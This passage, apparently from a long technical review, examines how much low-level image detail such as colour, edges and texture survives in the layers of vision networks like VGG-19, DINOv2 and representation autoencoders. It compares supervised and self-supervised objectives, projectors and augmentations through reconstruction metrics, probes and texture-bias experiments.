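In October 2025, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani applied feature inversion to VGG-19, DINOv2 and CLIP in *Readout Representation*. To keep the search from producing meaningless speckle, they adjusted the weights of an untrained convolutional network that generates the image, rather than the pixels themselves. This technique, called Deep Image Prior, favours smooth, connected shapes. Because the network hasn't been trained on photographs, it has no learned information about typical colours, such as green for lawns.

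The researchers also tested how much damage the features could take. They added random noise to the features of 64 ImageNet photographs before inverting them. They measured the damage as a correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between the original and the noisy features. At a distance of c, the noise has about

1 / (1 − c)² − 1

times the variance of the features. A distance of 0.7 therefore means that the noise has ten times the variance of the signal. The "representation size" of a layer is the largest distance at which the rebuilt image still has a correlation of more than 0.9 with the original.

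| Where the noise was added | Position among VGG-19's 16 convolutional layers | Representation size |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | before the first | 0.32 |
| conv1_1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| conv2_1 | 3 | 0.78 |
| conv3_1 | 5 | 0.73 |
| conv4_1 | 9 | 0.40 |
| conv5_1 | 13 | 0.11 |

Up to the fifth convolutional layer, the classifier's features allow a good reconstruction even when the noise in them is much stronger than the signal. At the thirteenth, they tolerate noise with only about a quarter of the signal's variance on average, and this limit varies greatly between photographs. A small disturbance at that layer is therefore enough to hide details of the image.

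The difference in noise tolerance between layers may come from their size rather than from training on labels. The first layer of VGG-19 outputs about 32 times as many numbers as the thirteenth, and when many numbers carry the same information, noise averages out. Onoo and colleagues found that layers with more numbers generally tolerated more noise, though this relationship weakened in deeper layers. They found similar tolerance in the lower and middle layers of DINOv2. They tested transformer layers only up to about three-quarters of the way through and did not test VGG-19's fully connected layers, so the comparison does not cover the final layers of either network.

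The method also clearly failed in some cases. Inverting CLIP often produced an image of one uniform colour, even from early layers. Images of pure random noise had a representation size of zero in every layer of VGG-19, including the first. An early layer with millions of outputs is unlikely to have lost that much information. More plausibly, the search failed for CLIP, and a generator biased towards smooth shapes cannot easily produce noise.

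The success criterion also misses uniform changes in brightness, because it relies on correlation. A rebuilt image of a lawn can be much too dark everywhere and still correlate perfectly with the original. However, Onoo and colleagues saw the same trends with four other measures of image similarity, including PSNR, which penalises such changes.

### Representation autoencoders

The most extensive evidence about last layers comes from work on image generators. Generators such as Stable Diffusion usually work on photographs compressed by an autoencoder, whose decoder turns the generator's output into images. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced the autoencoder's encoder with an existing network trained for recognition. They froze its weights and trained only a decoder, a large vision transformer that receives the patch tokens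 from the frozen encoder's last layer. They called the combination a representation autoencoder (RAE).

Many researchers had assumed that encoders such as DINOv2 keep the meaning of an image but drop its details, so that images could not be rebuilt well from their features. Zheng and colleagues compared three encoders with SD-VAE, the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion. They scored the reconstructions by rFID (lower is better) and trained a linear probe to predict object class from the same features.

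| Encoder | Training | rFID | Class probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-B | Predicting hidden pixels | 0.16 | 68.0% |
| DINOv2-B | Self-distillation | 0.49 | 84.5% |
| SigLIP2-B | Captions and image tasks | 0.53 | 79.1% |
| SD-VAE | Reconstruction | 0.62 | 8.0% |

All three frozen encoders beat an autoencoder built for reconstruction. MAE did best by a wide margin, as expected of the only one of the three trained to predict raw pixels. Encoder size hardly mattered, since small, medium and large versions of DINOv2 scored between 0.49 and 0.52 (lower is better). A larger decoder improved the score from 0.58 to 0.49.

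Zheng and colleagues concluded that even small encoders preserve enough low-level detail for decoding. Whether that follows depends on what rFID measures.

### Realistic and faithful reconstructions

To compute rFID, one passes all the originals and all the reconstructions through Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet labels. The mean μ and covariance Σ of its features for the originals are then compared with those for the reconstructions, μ̂ and Σ̂:

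rFID = ‖μ − μ̂‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ̂ − 2(ΣΣ̂)^½)

This formula doesn't compare each reconstruction with its own original. If a decoder rebuilt all 50,000 validation photographs perfectly but returned them in the wrong order, rFID would be zero. A low score shows that the reconstructions look like photographs as a group, but the pebbles in any one of them may still differ from those in its original.

Training also encourages RAE decoders to invent pebbles. Zheng and colleagues trained theirs with three losses: the average difference between pixels, a perceptual loss called LPIPS, and an adversarial loss. The adversarial loss comes from a second network that learns to distinguish reconstructions from real photographs, while the decoder learns to produce reconstructions that it mistakes for real ones. Where the features don't specify how the pebbles lie, this loss favours plausible gravel over a smooth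 grey patch, which the second network would recognise as a reconstruction.

PSNR compares each reconstruction with its own original, pixel by pixel. On the usual scale from 0 to 255,

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / RMSE)

where RMSE is the root-mean-square error of a pixel value. By this measure, last-layer DINOv2 falls far behind SD-VAE. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DecQ*, list 19.13 dB for the RAE with DINOv2-B and 26.90 dB for SD-VAE, which correspond to typical errors of about 28 and 12. In their figures, the RAE's advantage in rFID disappears too, with 0.69 against 0.61 for SD-VAE. Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *HiRAE*, give 18.80 dB and an rFID of 0.57 for the same kind of RAE. The rFID of last-layer DINOv2 thus ranges from 0.49 to 0.69 between papers, which is enough to reverse its ranking against SD-VAE, whereas its PSNR is always about 19 dB.

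The usual constants for normalising ImageNet photographs imply that pixel values have a standard deviation of about 58. An error of 29 would therefore leave a quarter of the variance between pixels unexplained. Replacing every photograph with uniform grey would give about 13 dB. A decoder can therefore recover a good deal from DINOv2's last layer, probably most of the broad areas of light and colour, but much less than from SD-VAE.

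Feature size can't explain why DINOv2-B's reconstructions are worse than SD-VAE's. For a 256 by 256 pixel image, DINOv2-B's last layer has 256 tokens of 768 numbers, or 196,608 in total, exactly as many as the image itself. SD-VAE compresses the same image to 4,096 numbers. DINOv2's patches are 14 pixels wide, so 256 of them cover only 224 by 224 pixels, and the image has to be shrunk a little first. That may blur fine texture slightly, but it is unlikely to account for the 8 dB difference.

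PSNR has its own weakness as evidence about image statistics, because it counts misplaced detail as error. In a patch of gravel whose pixels alternate between 71 and 129 like a chessboard, a decoder that paints every pixel 100 is off by 29 at each one. It gets the average brightness right but loses every edge. A decoder that makes every pixel 29 too bright has the same error but keeps all the edges. A decoder that shifts the correct pattern one pixel to the left is off by 58 at every pixel, so it scores worse than both, even though it gets the patch's average colour, edge density and texture complexity right.

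Reconstructions that score 19 dB could therefore keep all three of Mahaut and Baroni's statistics or lose some of them. Computing the statistics for both the originals and the reconstructions would be a simple way to find out.

For now, the best evidence on this point is visual. Wang and colleagues show RAE reconstructions with missing texture and shifted colours, including wrong background colours. They suggest that training DINOv2 to give matching outputs for altered views of an image makes it less sensitive to colour and texture. In *Both Semantics and Reconstruction Matter*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found artefacts in faces and lettering, where small misplaced details are easy to notice. They also report that an RAE can match an ordinary autoencoder on rFID while scoring far lower on PSNR.

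### Adding earlier layers

If DINO's last layer lacks detail that its earlier layers have, giving the decoder those earlier layers too should improve the rebuilt images. Singh, Zheng and colleagues tested this in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (May 2026) using DINOv3-L, which has 24 layers. They summed the features of the last few layers, so the decoder's input stayed the same size however many layers they included.

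| Layers added up | PSNR | Typical pixel error | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only (RAE baseline) | 18.93 dB | 29 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 19.44 dB | 27 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 20.50 dB | 24 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 21.92 dB | 20 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 23.30 dB | 17 | 0.26 |
| 23 | 27.03 dB | 11 | 0.18 |

With 23 layers, the typical error falls from about 29 to 11, roughly the level of SD-VAE. The baseline may come from a different DINO encoder, but reconstruction improved with each layer added, so DINOv3-L's last layer alone must have a PSNR below the 19.44 dB of its last two. Combining up to eight layers with a fixed random projection gave almost the same PSNR as adding them.

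By the data-processing inequality, the earlier layers contain all the information about an image that the last layer does. The last layer can contain less, and in practice a large decoder recovers far more detail when it also has the earlier layers. The last layer of a self-supervised model has therefore lost much detail that was easy to decode earlier in the network. When Mahaut and Baroni describe DINOv2 as preserving edge and colour properties to the end, they are describing how images group together, not a complete record of the pixels.

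Adding the earlier layers barely reduced class information. A linear probe identified the ImageNet class of 85.39% of images from the last layer alone and 85.24% from the sum of 23 layers. The same features can evidently hold both fine detail and class information.

Singh and colleagues also trained a model to predict the next frames of a video recorded by a moving robot. With last-layer features, the predicted frames flickered, and the number of windows in a building could change from one frame to the next. The flicker largely went away when they used features from earlier layers as well. The predictor may have caused some of these errors, but a changing number of windows is to be expected when a decoder has to make up missing detail.

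In a similar approach, Wang and colleagues left DINOv2's last layer unchanged and gave the decoder eight extra tokens. An attention mechanism, trained together with the decoder, fills these tokens with information from four earlier points in the frozen network. PSNR rose from 19.13 to 22.76 dB, which reduces the typical error from 28 to 19 on a 0–255 scale. The eight tokens hold 6,144 numbers, about 3% of what the decoder already had. This is too few to record the texture of every patch, so part of the gain may come from properties of the whole image, such as its overall colour. Background colours became more accurate in the researchers' examples, which fits this explanation.

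### Which layers contribute most

Du, Xie and colleagues (September 2026) measured how much each of 23 layers of DINOv3-L contributes to reconstruction in *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants. A layer's Shapley value here is the average rise in PSNR when that layer is added, taken over many random orders of adding the layers.

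Suppose a decoder scores 10 dB with no layer, 25 dB with an early layer, 19 dB with a late one and 27 dB with both. The early layer adds 15 dB if it is added first and 8 dB if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 11.5 dB. The late layer adds 9 dB if it is added first and 2 dB if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 5.5 dB. The two values add up to the total improvement of 17 dB.

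The five shallowest layers had the largest values, both for a standard decoder and for one that Du and colleagues had trained to depend less on any particular layer. When they removed a single shallow layer, the standard decoder lost up to 3 dB, even with the other 22 layers available.

The second decoder was trained on random selections of layers. At each step, the researchers dropped each layer with 95% probability and averaged the rest, usually one or two. The table compares this decoder with decoders trained on one fixed combination of layers.

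| Decoder trained on | Tested on 23 layers | Tested on 7 layers | Tested on layer 11 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 layers | 27.04 dB | 12.51 dB | 14.31 dB |
| 7 layers | 18.37 dB | 22.58 dB | 17.50 dB |
| Random selections | 27.52 dB | 23.77 dB | 25.13 dB |

These tests show that a poor reconstruction can be the result of a poor decoder. The features of layer 11 were identical in all three tests, but the typical pixel error was 49 with the first decoder and 14 with the last. The first decoder alone would have suggested that a middle layer of DINOv3 retains almost nothing. Its score of 12.51 dB on seven layers is no better than that of a uniform grey image, and its reconstructions were pale and nearly uniform.

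With the best decoder, layer 11 alone also did better than the average of layer 11 and six deeper layers. Including the deeper layers apparently reduced the detail.

Images can be rebuilt from a middle layer with a PSNR of about 25 dB, but the PSNR from the last layer stays below 19.44 dB even with a decoder trained specifically for it. Part of this gap may come from the training method. Standard RAE decoders are trained on features with added random noise, whose standard deviation can be as high as 0.8, compared with about 1 for the features themselves. This makes the decoders better at handling a generator's imperfect output, but also less sensitive to faint signals. Du and colleagues added no such noise when they trained on random selections. If the last layer encodes the colour of a lawn in very small differences, a standard RAE decoder would tend to miss it, so a low PSNR may be partly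 due to details being encoded faintly.

PSNR also rose when Singh and colleagues trained their decoder on more images while keeping the encoder frozen. It went from 27.04 to 29.13 dB with 23 layers and from 22.58 to 24.18 dB with seven. It would probably rise with the last layer alone as well, so every PSNR here is a lower limit on what a decoder could recover.

Du and colleagues' results also show that PSNR can improve while rFID gets worse. With their decoder trained on random selections, reconstructions from the 23-layer features matched the original pixels more closely (PSNR rose from 27.04 to 27.52 dB) but were less realistic as measured by Inception features (rFID rose from 0.18 to 0.42).

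### Detail that hardly moves the features

Zhu and colleagues found that a small change to the features can hold a lot of detail. They trained a module to correct the last-layer features of DINOv3-L with information from all 24 layers. To keep the result suitable for a generator, they limited the total correction to 25% of the size of the last-layer features, with at most 2.5% from the eight shallowest layers, 7.5% from the middle eight and 15% from the deepest eight.

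On 5,000 validation photographs, this reached 26.38 dB, compared with 22.67 dB for Singh and colleagues' seven-layer version. Images of the same class largely remained neighbours. A nearest-neighbour study might therefore show little difference between the corrected and original features, even though a decoder would recover much more of the photograph from the corrected ones. The same kind of detail could in principle remain despite the falling scores of Mahaut and Baroni's classifiers.

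When Zhu and colleagues removed the limits in a variant of their system, rFID fell from 0.230 to 0.023, far below any other value reported for these encoders. The encoder's layers together evidently contain nearly everything needed for a convincing reconstruction. However, the resulting representation was much harder for a generator to learn.

Zhang and colleagues retrained DINOv2-B to support pixel reconstruction while still reproducing the features of the original, frozen DINOv2. PSNR reached 28.79 dB, a typical error of about 9, with only 24,576 numbers per image. Like Bolya and colleagues' retraining of Perception Encoder, this shows that the output can carry fine detail if the encoder is trained to preserve it, but not how much the original output held.

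### The missing comparison with a classifier

A comparison of training objectives should include the same decoder trained on a classifier's last layer. None of Zheng and colleagues' three encoders, or of the eight families that Singh and colleagues used, which include MAE, DINOv2 and CLIP, was trained on class labels. The RAE results therefore show that DINO's last layer has lost easily decodable detail, but not that a classifier's last layer has lost more.

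The evidence from classifiers is too incomplete to fill the gap. Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered colour and layout from top layers, Onoo and colleagues did not go beyond the convolutional layers of VGG-19, and i-RevNet keeps all the image information up to its final averaging step because its designers made it reversible. None of these studies gives a comparable score for a self-supervised network at its last layer.

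ViT-L and DINOv3-L would make a good pair for such a test, since both are transformers with about 300 million parameters. The result could depend on which tokens the decoder receives. Singh and colleagues gave their decoder the patch tokens and discarded the class token. In a transformer that predicts the label from the class token alone, the patch tokens leaving the last layer have no effect on the loss, so training doesn't directly cause them to discard details such as the colour of a lawn. A decoder might rebuild a photograph quite well from these patch tokens but very poorly from the class token.

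## Experiments that change only the objective or the output head

Mahaut and Baroni's classifiers differ from DINOv2 in size, training images and distance from the loss, as well as in objective. Published models usually differ in their augmentations too, because each objective works best with a different strength of augmentation. In the SimCLR paper, Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with and without labels and varied the strength of the colour distortion. Increasing it from an eighth of the normal strength to full strength raised SimCLR's ImageNet accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2% but lowered the classifier's from 77.0% to 75.7%. Researchers who tune each method separately will therefore tend to give classifiers mild colour changes and SimCLR strong ones, and this difference alone could affect how much colour information each network keeps.

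When the architecture and training images are the same, a classifier can match a self-supervised model on texture. The same paper compares two wide versions of ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, one with labels and one with SimCLR. Linear probes for texture categories such as "braided" reached 78.7% on the classifier and 78.9% on SimCLR. In the probes by Odonnat and colleagues, a label-trained transformer trailed DINOv2 by 9 points on the same categories. That gap may be due more to DINOv2's training data or its patch-level task than to its lack of labels.

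### Same network, different objective

Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021), in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, examined where in a network the two objectives start to produce different representations. They trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, three times with labels and three times with SimCLR, and compared layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA). To compute it, one subtracts the average representation from each image's representation and makes a table, K, of the inner products between every pair of images. A second layer gives a second table, L. Then

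CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The result is 1 if the two layers arrange the images identically, apart from rotation and overall scale.

CKA mostly reflects the properties that change a layer's activations the most. The example layer described earlier has two numbers, 10 or 0 for the animal and 1 or 0 for the background. If a second layer keeps the animal number and drops the background number, the CKA between the two layers is still 0.99995 over four images that cover every combination.

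In Grigg and colleagues' experiments, CKA between corresponding layers of SimCLR and the classifier was high for most of the depth and fell rapidly in the last group of blocks. Class probes kept improving to the end of both encoders, so both were still separating classes while they diverged. The researchers also compared the representations of two altered copies of each test image. In SimCLR, the copies became more alike with depth, most of all in the last few layers. In the classifier, the copies became less alike until the last group of blocks, where they converged slightly. The classifier's late layers moved quickly towards an arrangement based on class alone.

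SimCLR's late layers therefore suppress differences between altered copies of a photograph more than a classifier's do. SimCLR's alterations include colour distortion, so this result fits poorly with a simple division between classifiers that drop low-level properties and self-supervised networks that keep them. But it is weak evidence about colour in particular, because Grigg and colleagues did not separate colour changes from cropping, and they altered the images for each network as in its training, which meant milder changes for the classifier. They also trained SimCLR for 1,300 passes through the images and the classifier for 300.

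*Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised* (2022) extended the comparison to other self-supervised methods and again found the largest differences in the final layer. DeepCluster learns without labels by clustering images, but its representations were more similar to a classifier's than those of MoCo and Barlow Twins, two joint-embedding methods, were to each other.

The differences are even larger between joint-embedding models and models that reconstruct pixels. *Objectives Matter* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) compared MoCo-v3, DINO and MAE, each using a ViT-B trained on ImageNet. MoCo-v3 and DINO had very similar representations up to the last three blocks, while MAE differed from both starting in the early blocks. The objective also mattered more than the architecture, since a joint-embedding transformer resembled a joint-embedding convolutional network more than it resembled MAE.

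Shekhar and colleagues then trained linear probes for object class on the class token, using either the last layer alone or all layers together.

| Network | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 77.8% | 77.2% |
| MoCo-v3 | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| MAE | 67.7% | 70.1% |

Earlier layers helped only in MAE, where some class information was easier to read from them than from the final layer. Retraining all of MAE's weights to predict labels removed this benefit, so label training had made that information available in the final layer. The retraining also made MAE much more similar to MoCo-v3, as measured by CKA.

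Retraining MAE on labels also removed information about which way the animal or object in a photograph faces. Shekhar and colleagues trained a diffusion model to generate images from a representation and drew several samples for each photograph. Properties that the representation encodes should stay the same across samples, while others vary. Samples from the original MAE always faced the same way as the animal or object in the photograph. After retraining, they faced either way, as did samples from MoCo-v3 and DINO.

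This is a rare test of a network before and after label training, with the same architecture and starting weights. It suggests that label training can make a network drop a property that pixel reconstruction had preserved, in this case the direction an animal faces. However, classifier training usually includes random mirror-image flips, which may have caused the change. The direction an animal faces also has no effect on Mahaut and Baroni's three statistics.

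### Low and high frequencies

Self-supervised models also differ from one another in how much fine detail they keep. In *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared MoCo-v3 with SimMIM, a masked model that predicts pixels through a shallow output head. Both were ViT-B networks trained on ImageNet. The researchers treated an image's 196 tokens as a 14-by-14 grid and used Fourier analysis to separate gradual changes across the grid (low frequencies) from abrupt ones (high frequencies). High frequencies were much weaker in MoCo-v3 than in SimMIM.

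Frequencies in the token grid measure how tokens vary between patches, not how pixels vary in the photograph. If gravel fills the image, every patch may have nearly the same token. The grid then has almost no high frequencies, even if each token encodes the gravel's roughness exactly. Weak high frequencies in MoCo-v3 therefore show that neighbouring tokens differ little, but the model may still encode texture complexity.

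Park and colleagues therefore altered the photographs too. When they added high-frequency noise, linear classifiers lost much more accuracy on SimMIM's features than on MoCo-v3's. In tests on photographs with altered textures, MoCo-v3 depended more on shape, and SimMIM more on texture, than a ViT trained on labels.

The classifier fell between two self-supervised networks on this test. Together with the CKA results, this means "self-supervised" is too broad to predict what a network keeps. Contrastive and masked models differ from each other at least as much as either differs from a classifier.

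DINOv2 belongs to both groups, since it combines an image-level task with a masked one. Park and colleagues built a simple hybrid by adding MoCo-v3's loss, weighted 0.2, to SimMIM's, weighted 0.8. High frequencies grew in the hybrid's early layers and shrank in its last ones, so its late layers behaved like those of a contrastive model. Adding a masked task evidently doesn't guarantee fine spatial detail at the end of the network, though DINOv2 may differ from this hybrid because its masked task predicts features instead of pixels.

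### Same objective, different head

Researchers usually measure a classifier's features right before the loss, but a joint-embedding model's features several layers earlier. Experiments with the projector show how much this difference matters.

SimCLR's projector removes much of the information about how an image was altered. In addition to the rotation and Sobel-filter tests described earlier, Chen and colleagues trained a small non-linear decoder to detect added noise. Its accuracy was 99.5% using the layer before the projector and 59.6% using the projector's output, compared with 50% for guessing. Both layers had 2,048 dimensions, so a narrower layer can't explain the drop.

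In *Guillotine Regularization* (2022), Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues put the same three-layer projector on ResNet-50 for both supervised and self-supervised training on ImageNet. In the self-supervised networks, class probes were up to 30 percentage points less accurate at the projector's output than at the encoder's, whereas in the supervised network they were more accurate at the projector's output.

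The researchers then kept SimCLR's loss and changed only the image pairs, from two altered copies of one photograph to two photographs of the same class. With this change, the projector's output became better than the encoder's for recognising ImageNet classes. Images generated from each layer seemed consistent with this. After ordinary SimCLR training, images generated from the projector's output for a golden retriever varied in breed, whereas after training with same-class pairs the breed stayed the same at every layer.

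The last layers thus seem to drop whatever distinguishes images that the loss treats as equivalent. This includes changes in colour and cropping for ordinary SimCLR, and any difference between images of the same class, such as two spaniels, for a classifier. Bordes and colleagues did not measure colour in this experiment, but they did in a smaller one with computer-generated scenes of an object on a coloured floor under a coloured spotlight.

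One experiment used linear regressions at every layer to predict an object's rotation, the position of the spotlight, and the hues of the floor and spotlight. In a SimCLR network, the regressions predicted all of these best from layers before the projector. They predicted the object's rotation best from the encoder's fourth block but the spotlight's hue best from the third, so hue had already become harder to predict within the encoder. In a supervised network trained to predict the object's rotation, rotation was easiest to predict from the last layer, but properties such as the spotlight's position were easiest to predict three to five layers earlier. Both objectives made some unneeded properties harder to predict near the loss. The supervised network did not learn to name objects, so its results may not carry over to ordinary classifiers.

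### Giving a classifier a projector

If much of a classifier's loss of detail comes from being close to the training objective, adding a projector should help the layer before it keep more detail. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Revisiting the Transferability of Supervised Pretraining* by inserting a two-layer projector between ResNet-50 and its label scores and removing it after training. They trained on 652 ImageNet classes, mostly living things, and used linear probes to test the frozen encoder on 348 classes of man-made objects. They used BYOL for comparison, a joint-embedding method that, like DINO, has a student and a slowly changing teacher.

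| Training | Without projector | With projector |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 54.4% | 64.1% |
| BYOL | 39.0% | 62.3% |

Without a projector, the self-supervised network did worse than the classifier. A classifier with a projector did slightly better than BYOL. In the ordinary classifier, accuracy on the unfamiliar classes fell in the last stage of the encoder, much as in a tunnel, but with a projector it rose throughout the encoder. The projector also kept images of the same class farther apart relative to the distance between classes.

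The projector also helped with surface properties. After training on all of ImageNet, it raised the classifier's accuracy on texture categories from 66.2% to 72.6% and on flower species from 83.7% to 93.5%. In a shorter training run, a minimal projector with only batch normalisation and ReLU, and about 4,000 learned weights, raised accuracy on unfamiliar classes from 55.9% to 60.5%. A classifier therefore doesn't need a large extra network to keep more detail in the layer before the projector.

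*No Reason for No Supervision* (Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues, 2022) showed with another set of ResNet-50 classifiers that depth still matters. The paper measured transfer to 13 other image datasets as the average log-odds of a correct answer, where 0 corresponds to 50% accuracy and 1.33 to about 79%.

| Hidden layers in projector | ImageNet accuracy | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| No projector | 79.7% | 0.25 |
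| 1 | 79.8% | 1.15 |
| 2 | 78.6% | 1.31 |
| 3 | 77.5% | 1.33 |

Adding one hidden layer greatly improved transfer without lowering ImageNet accuracy. Further layers improved transfer only a little more and made the encoder worse at the task it had been trained on. Each version was trained only once, but the gain from the first layer is too large to be explained by variation between runs.

With projectors, far fewer of the encoder's features were close to zero, and variance was spread more evenly across the features. Sariyildiz and colleagues attribute this to cross-entropy, which pushes the features nearest the loss towards a pattern with one active number per class. Several of their classifiers beat a DINO-trained ResNet-50 on both ImageNet and transfer tasks.

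These results make it unlikely that labels alone cause a classifier's last layer to lose detail. Much of this detail seems to disappear in whichever layers are closest to a training loss that treats different images as equivalent. DINOv2's encoder ends farther from its training loss than a classifier's last layer does, so Mahaut and Baroni's comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the objective. It is hard to tell by how much, because the projector studies measured classification and not grouping by colour or edges. Recognising texture categories and flower species depends partly on colour and edges, but a network can also use shape.

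### Same objective, different augmentations

Training a network to ignore colour can reduce the colour information in its features even before the projector. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, trained ResNet-18 with SimSiam, a joint-embedding method, at several strengths of colour distortion. The estimated mutual information between the encoder's output and a histogram of each image's red, green and blue values fell as the distortion got stronger. Accuracy also fell on flowers and food, where colour is an important clue.

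They then added a second task, AugSelf, in which a small network receives the representations of two altered copies and predicts how their alterations differed, for example in brightness or hue. The total loss is

L = L_SimSiam + λ L_AugSelf

where λ sets the weight of the new task. The network still has to match the two copies, but its encoder must also record how they differ. The projector makes this possible, since it can remove the extra information before the matching loss applies.

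| Linear probe on the encoder | Guessing | SimSiam | With AugSelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the colour channels | 16.7% | 24.7% | 60.5% |
| Flower species | 1% | 59.2% | 72.2% |

The task in the channel test is to identify which of the six possible orders of red, green and blue an image has, which is close to a test of colour warmth. Neither network was trained on images with reordered channels. SimSiam's score was not far above chance, so a self-supervised encoder can also make colour hard to read. This is consistent with SimCLR's near-perfect separation of colour and greyscale images, because detecting colour is much easier than detecting whether red and blue have been exchanged.

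AugSelf also made colour more prominent in examples from Lee and colleagues, where the nearest neighbours of a flower or car matched its colour more closely than they did without AugSelf. Most of the accuracy gain on flowers came from predicting colour changes. That task alone gave 71.1% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for predicting crops alone.

Training with labels also teaches a network to treat altered copies of a photograph alike, since every copy keeps the same label. When Lee and colleagues added AugSelf to a ResNet-50 classifier, accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.2% on flowers but only from 61.9% to 62.1% on texture categories. The gains might be smaller because label training had suppressed less colour to begin with, or because the classifier had no projector, so its features had to serve the label scores directly.

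*Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (Wang, Quercia and colleagues, 2025) recovers lost information by reconstructing images. The method alters an image in steps, for example rotating it by 10, 20 and then 30 degrees. It trains one part of the network's features to match across views, as usual, while small decoders use the other part to rebuild the images from the intermediate steps.

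To test the result, they gave a frozen encoder an image and an altered copy, then trained a small non-linear decoder to predict the size of the alteration. The table shows R² for ViT-L networks, where 1 is a perfect prediction. iBOT combines self-distillation with masked feature prediction, and DINOv2's patch-level task is based on it.

| Network | Colour change | With reconstruction | Rotation | With reconstruction |
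|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 0.575 | 0.723 | 0.288 | 0.705 |
| iBOT | 0.913 | 0.943 | 0.238 | 0.937 |
| DINOv2 | 0.910 | 0.933 | 0.774 | 0.840 |

DINOv2 and iBOT retained far more information about colour changes than SimCLR, even without reconstruction. This fits the earlier suggestion that DINOv2's patch-level task encourages it to encode colour, although SimCLR differs from the other two in more than this task. Wang and colleagues trained their DINOv2 from scratch on 1,000-class ImageNet, with an encoder about the size of Mahaut and Baroni's ViT-L. Colour changes can therefore remain recoverable without the original DINOv2's 142 million curated images or billion parameters.

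Reconstruction also didn't harm recognition. ImageNet accuracy rose slightly, from 82.60% to 82.73% in DINOv2 and from 81.00% to 81.44% in iBOT.

The table includes no classifier, so it provides limited evidence about the effect of labels. *Equivariant Representation Learning for Augmentation-based Self-Supervised Learning via Image Reconstruction* (2024) reports a colour score of only 0.229 for a supervised network on CIFAR-10, but the tiny images and different test procedure make this score hard to compare with those in the table.

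### What a decisive comparison would need

A decisive experiment would train the same encoder, with the same projector, on the same images for the same number of passes, and change only the objective. The objectives could be label prediction, joint embedding and pixel prediction. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues have already trained MAE and DINOv3 on ImageNet with the same ViT-L encoder, so adding a label-trained ViT-L would be a good start. A similar test for convolutional networks could compare the DINOv3 versions of ConvNeXt with their label-trained counterparts, if someone trained both on the same data.

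Augmentation is the hardest thing to match, because SimCLR needs strong colour distortion and next-pixel prediction needs none. The practical solution is to train each network both with and without colour distortion, so that augmentation varies independently of the objective. This barely lowers classifier accuracy. In the SimCLR paper, ResNet-50 lost only about one percentage point with full-strength distortion.

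Researchers would then need to test for edge density, colour warmth and texture complexity at the end of the encoder, inside the projector and just before the loss. At each point, they would use Mahaut and Baroni's neighbour score as well as linear and non-linear decoders. *EquiCaps* (2025) includes a suitable colour test, in which a linear layer uses features from frozen networks, including a supervised ResNet-18, SimCLR and VICReg, to predict the hue of the floor and spotlight in generated scenes. Photographs would need an extra control, such as randomly recolouring each image, to stop a decoder from guessing the colour from the class.

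The two main explanations predict different results for a classifier with a projector. If labels cause the decline in grouping by colour, it should still appear by the end of the encoder, as it did in ViT-L. If proximity to the loss causes it, grouping should hold steady through the encoder and decline in the projector, and DINOv2's projector should show a similar decline.

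## Whether networks' decisions and similarity judgements depend on low-level statistics

A network's answers can depend on texture even if its last layer no longer groups images by texture. Suppose an early layer detects wrinkled grey skin and later layers turn this into evidence for "elephant". The last layer would then place the image near other images of elephants, regardless of how rough or smooth those images are overall. Mahaut and Baroni's score for texture complexity would fall, even though the network had used texture to reach its answer.

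Researchers can edit images and watch how the network's output changes. They can also search for different images that produce the same activity in a layer, or test whether distances in a network match people's judgements of small distortions.

### Cats with elephant skin

The best-known test puts texture and shape in conflict. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the textures of another, to make images such as a cat with elephant skin. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified the original cat as a tabby with 71.1% probability and a patch of elephant skin as an Indian elephant with 81.4% probability. It classified the cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant with 63.9% probability, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers.

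The researchers made 1,280 such images from 16 categories and showed them to people and to four classifiers. The usual score is the shape bias,

shape bias = S / (S + T)

where S is the number of answers that match the shape and T the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither don't count. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

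Texture predicts ImageNet labels well. A version of ResNet-50 that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct label among its top five answers for 70.0% of photographs, against 92.9% for the ordinary network. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, the patch-based network scored only 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images reached 79.0% on them, and its shape bias rose to 81%. Whether a network trained on labels relies on texture therefore depends on whether texture predicts those labels.

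As in the probes on such images, "texture" here means more than roughness. It covers even a wall of bottles side by side.

### Removing one property at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue that the conflict images unfairly favour texture. Style transfer spreads the elephant skin over the background as well as the cat, and it also transfers colour and small pieces of outline. Participants in the original experiment also chose their answers from icons showing object outlines, which may have made them more likely to answer by shape.

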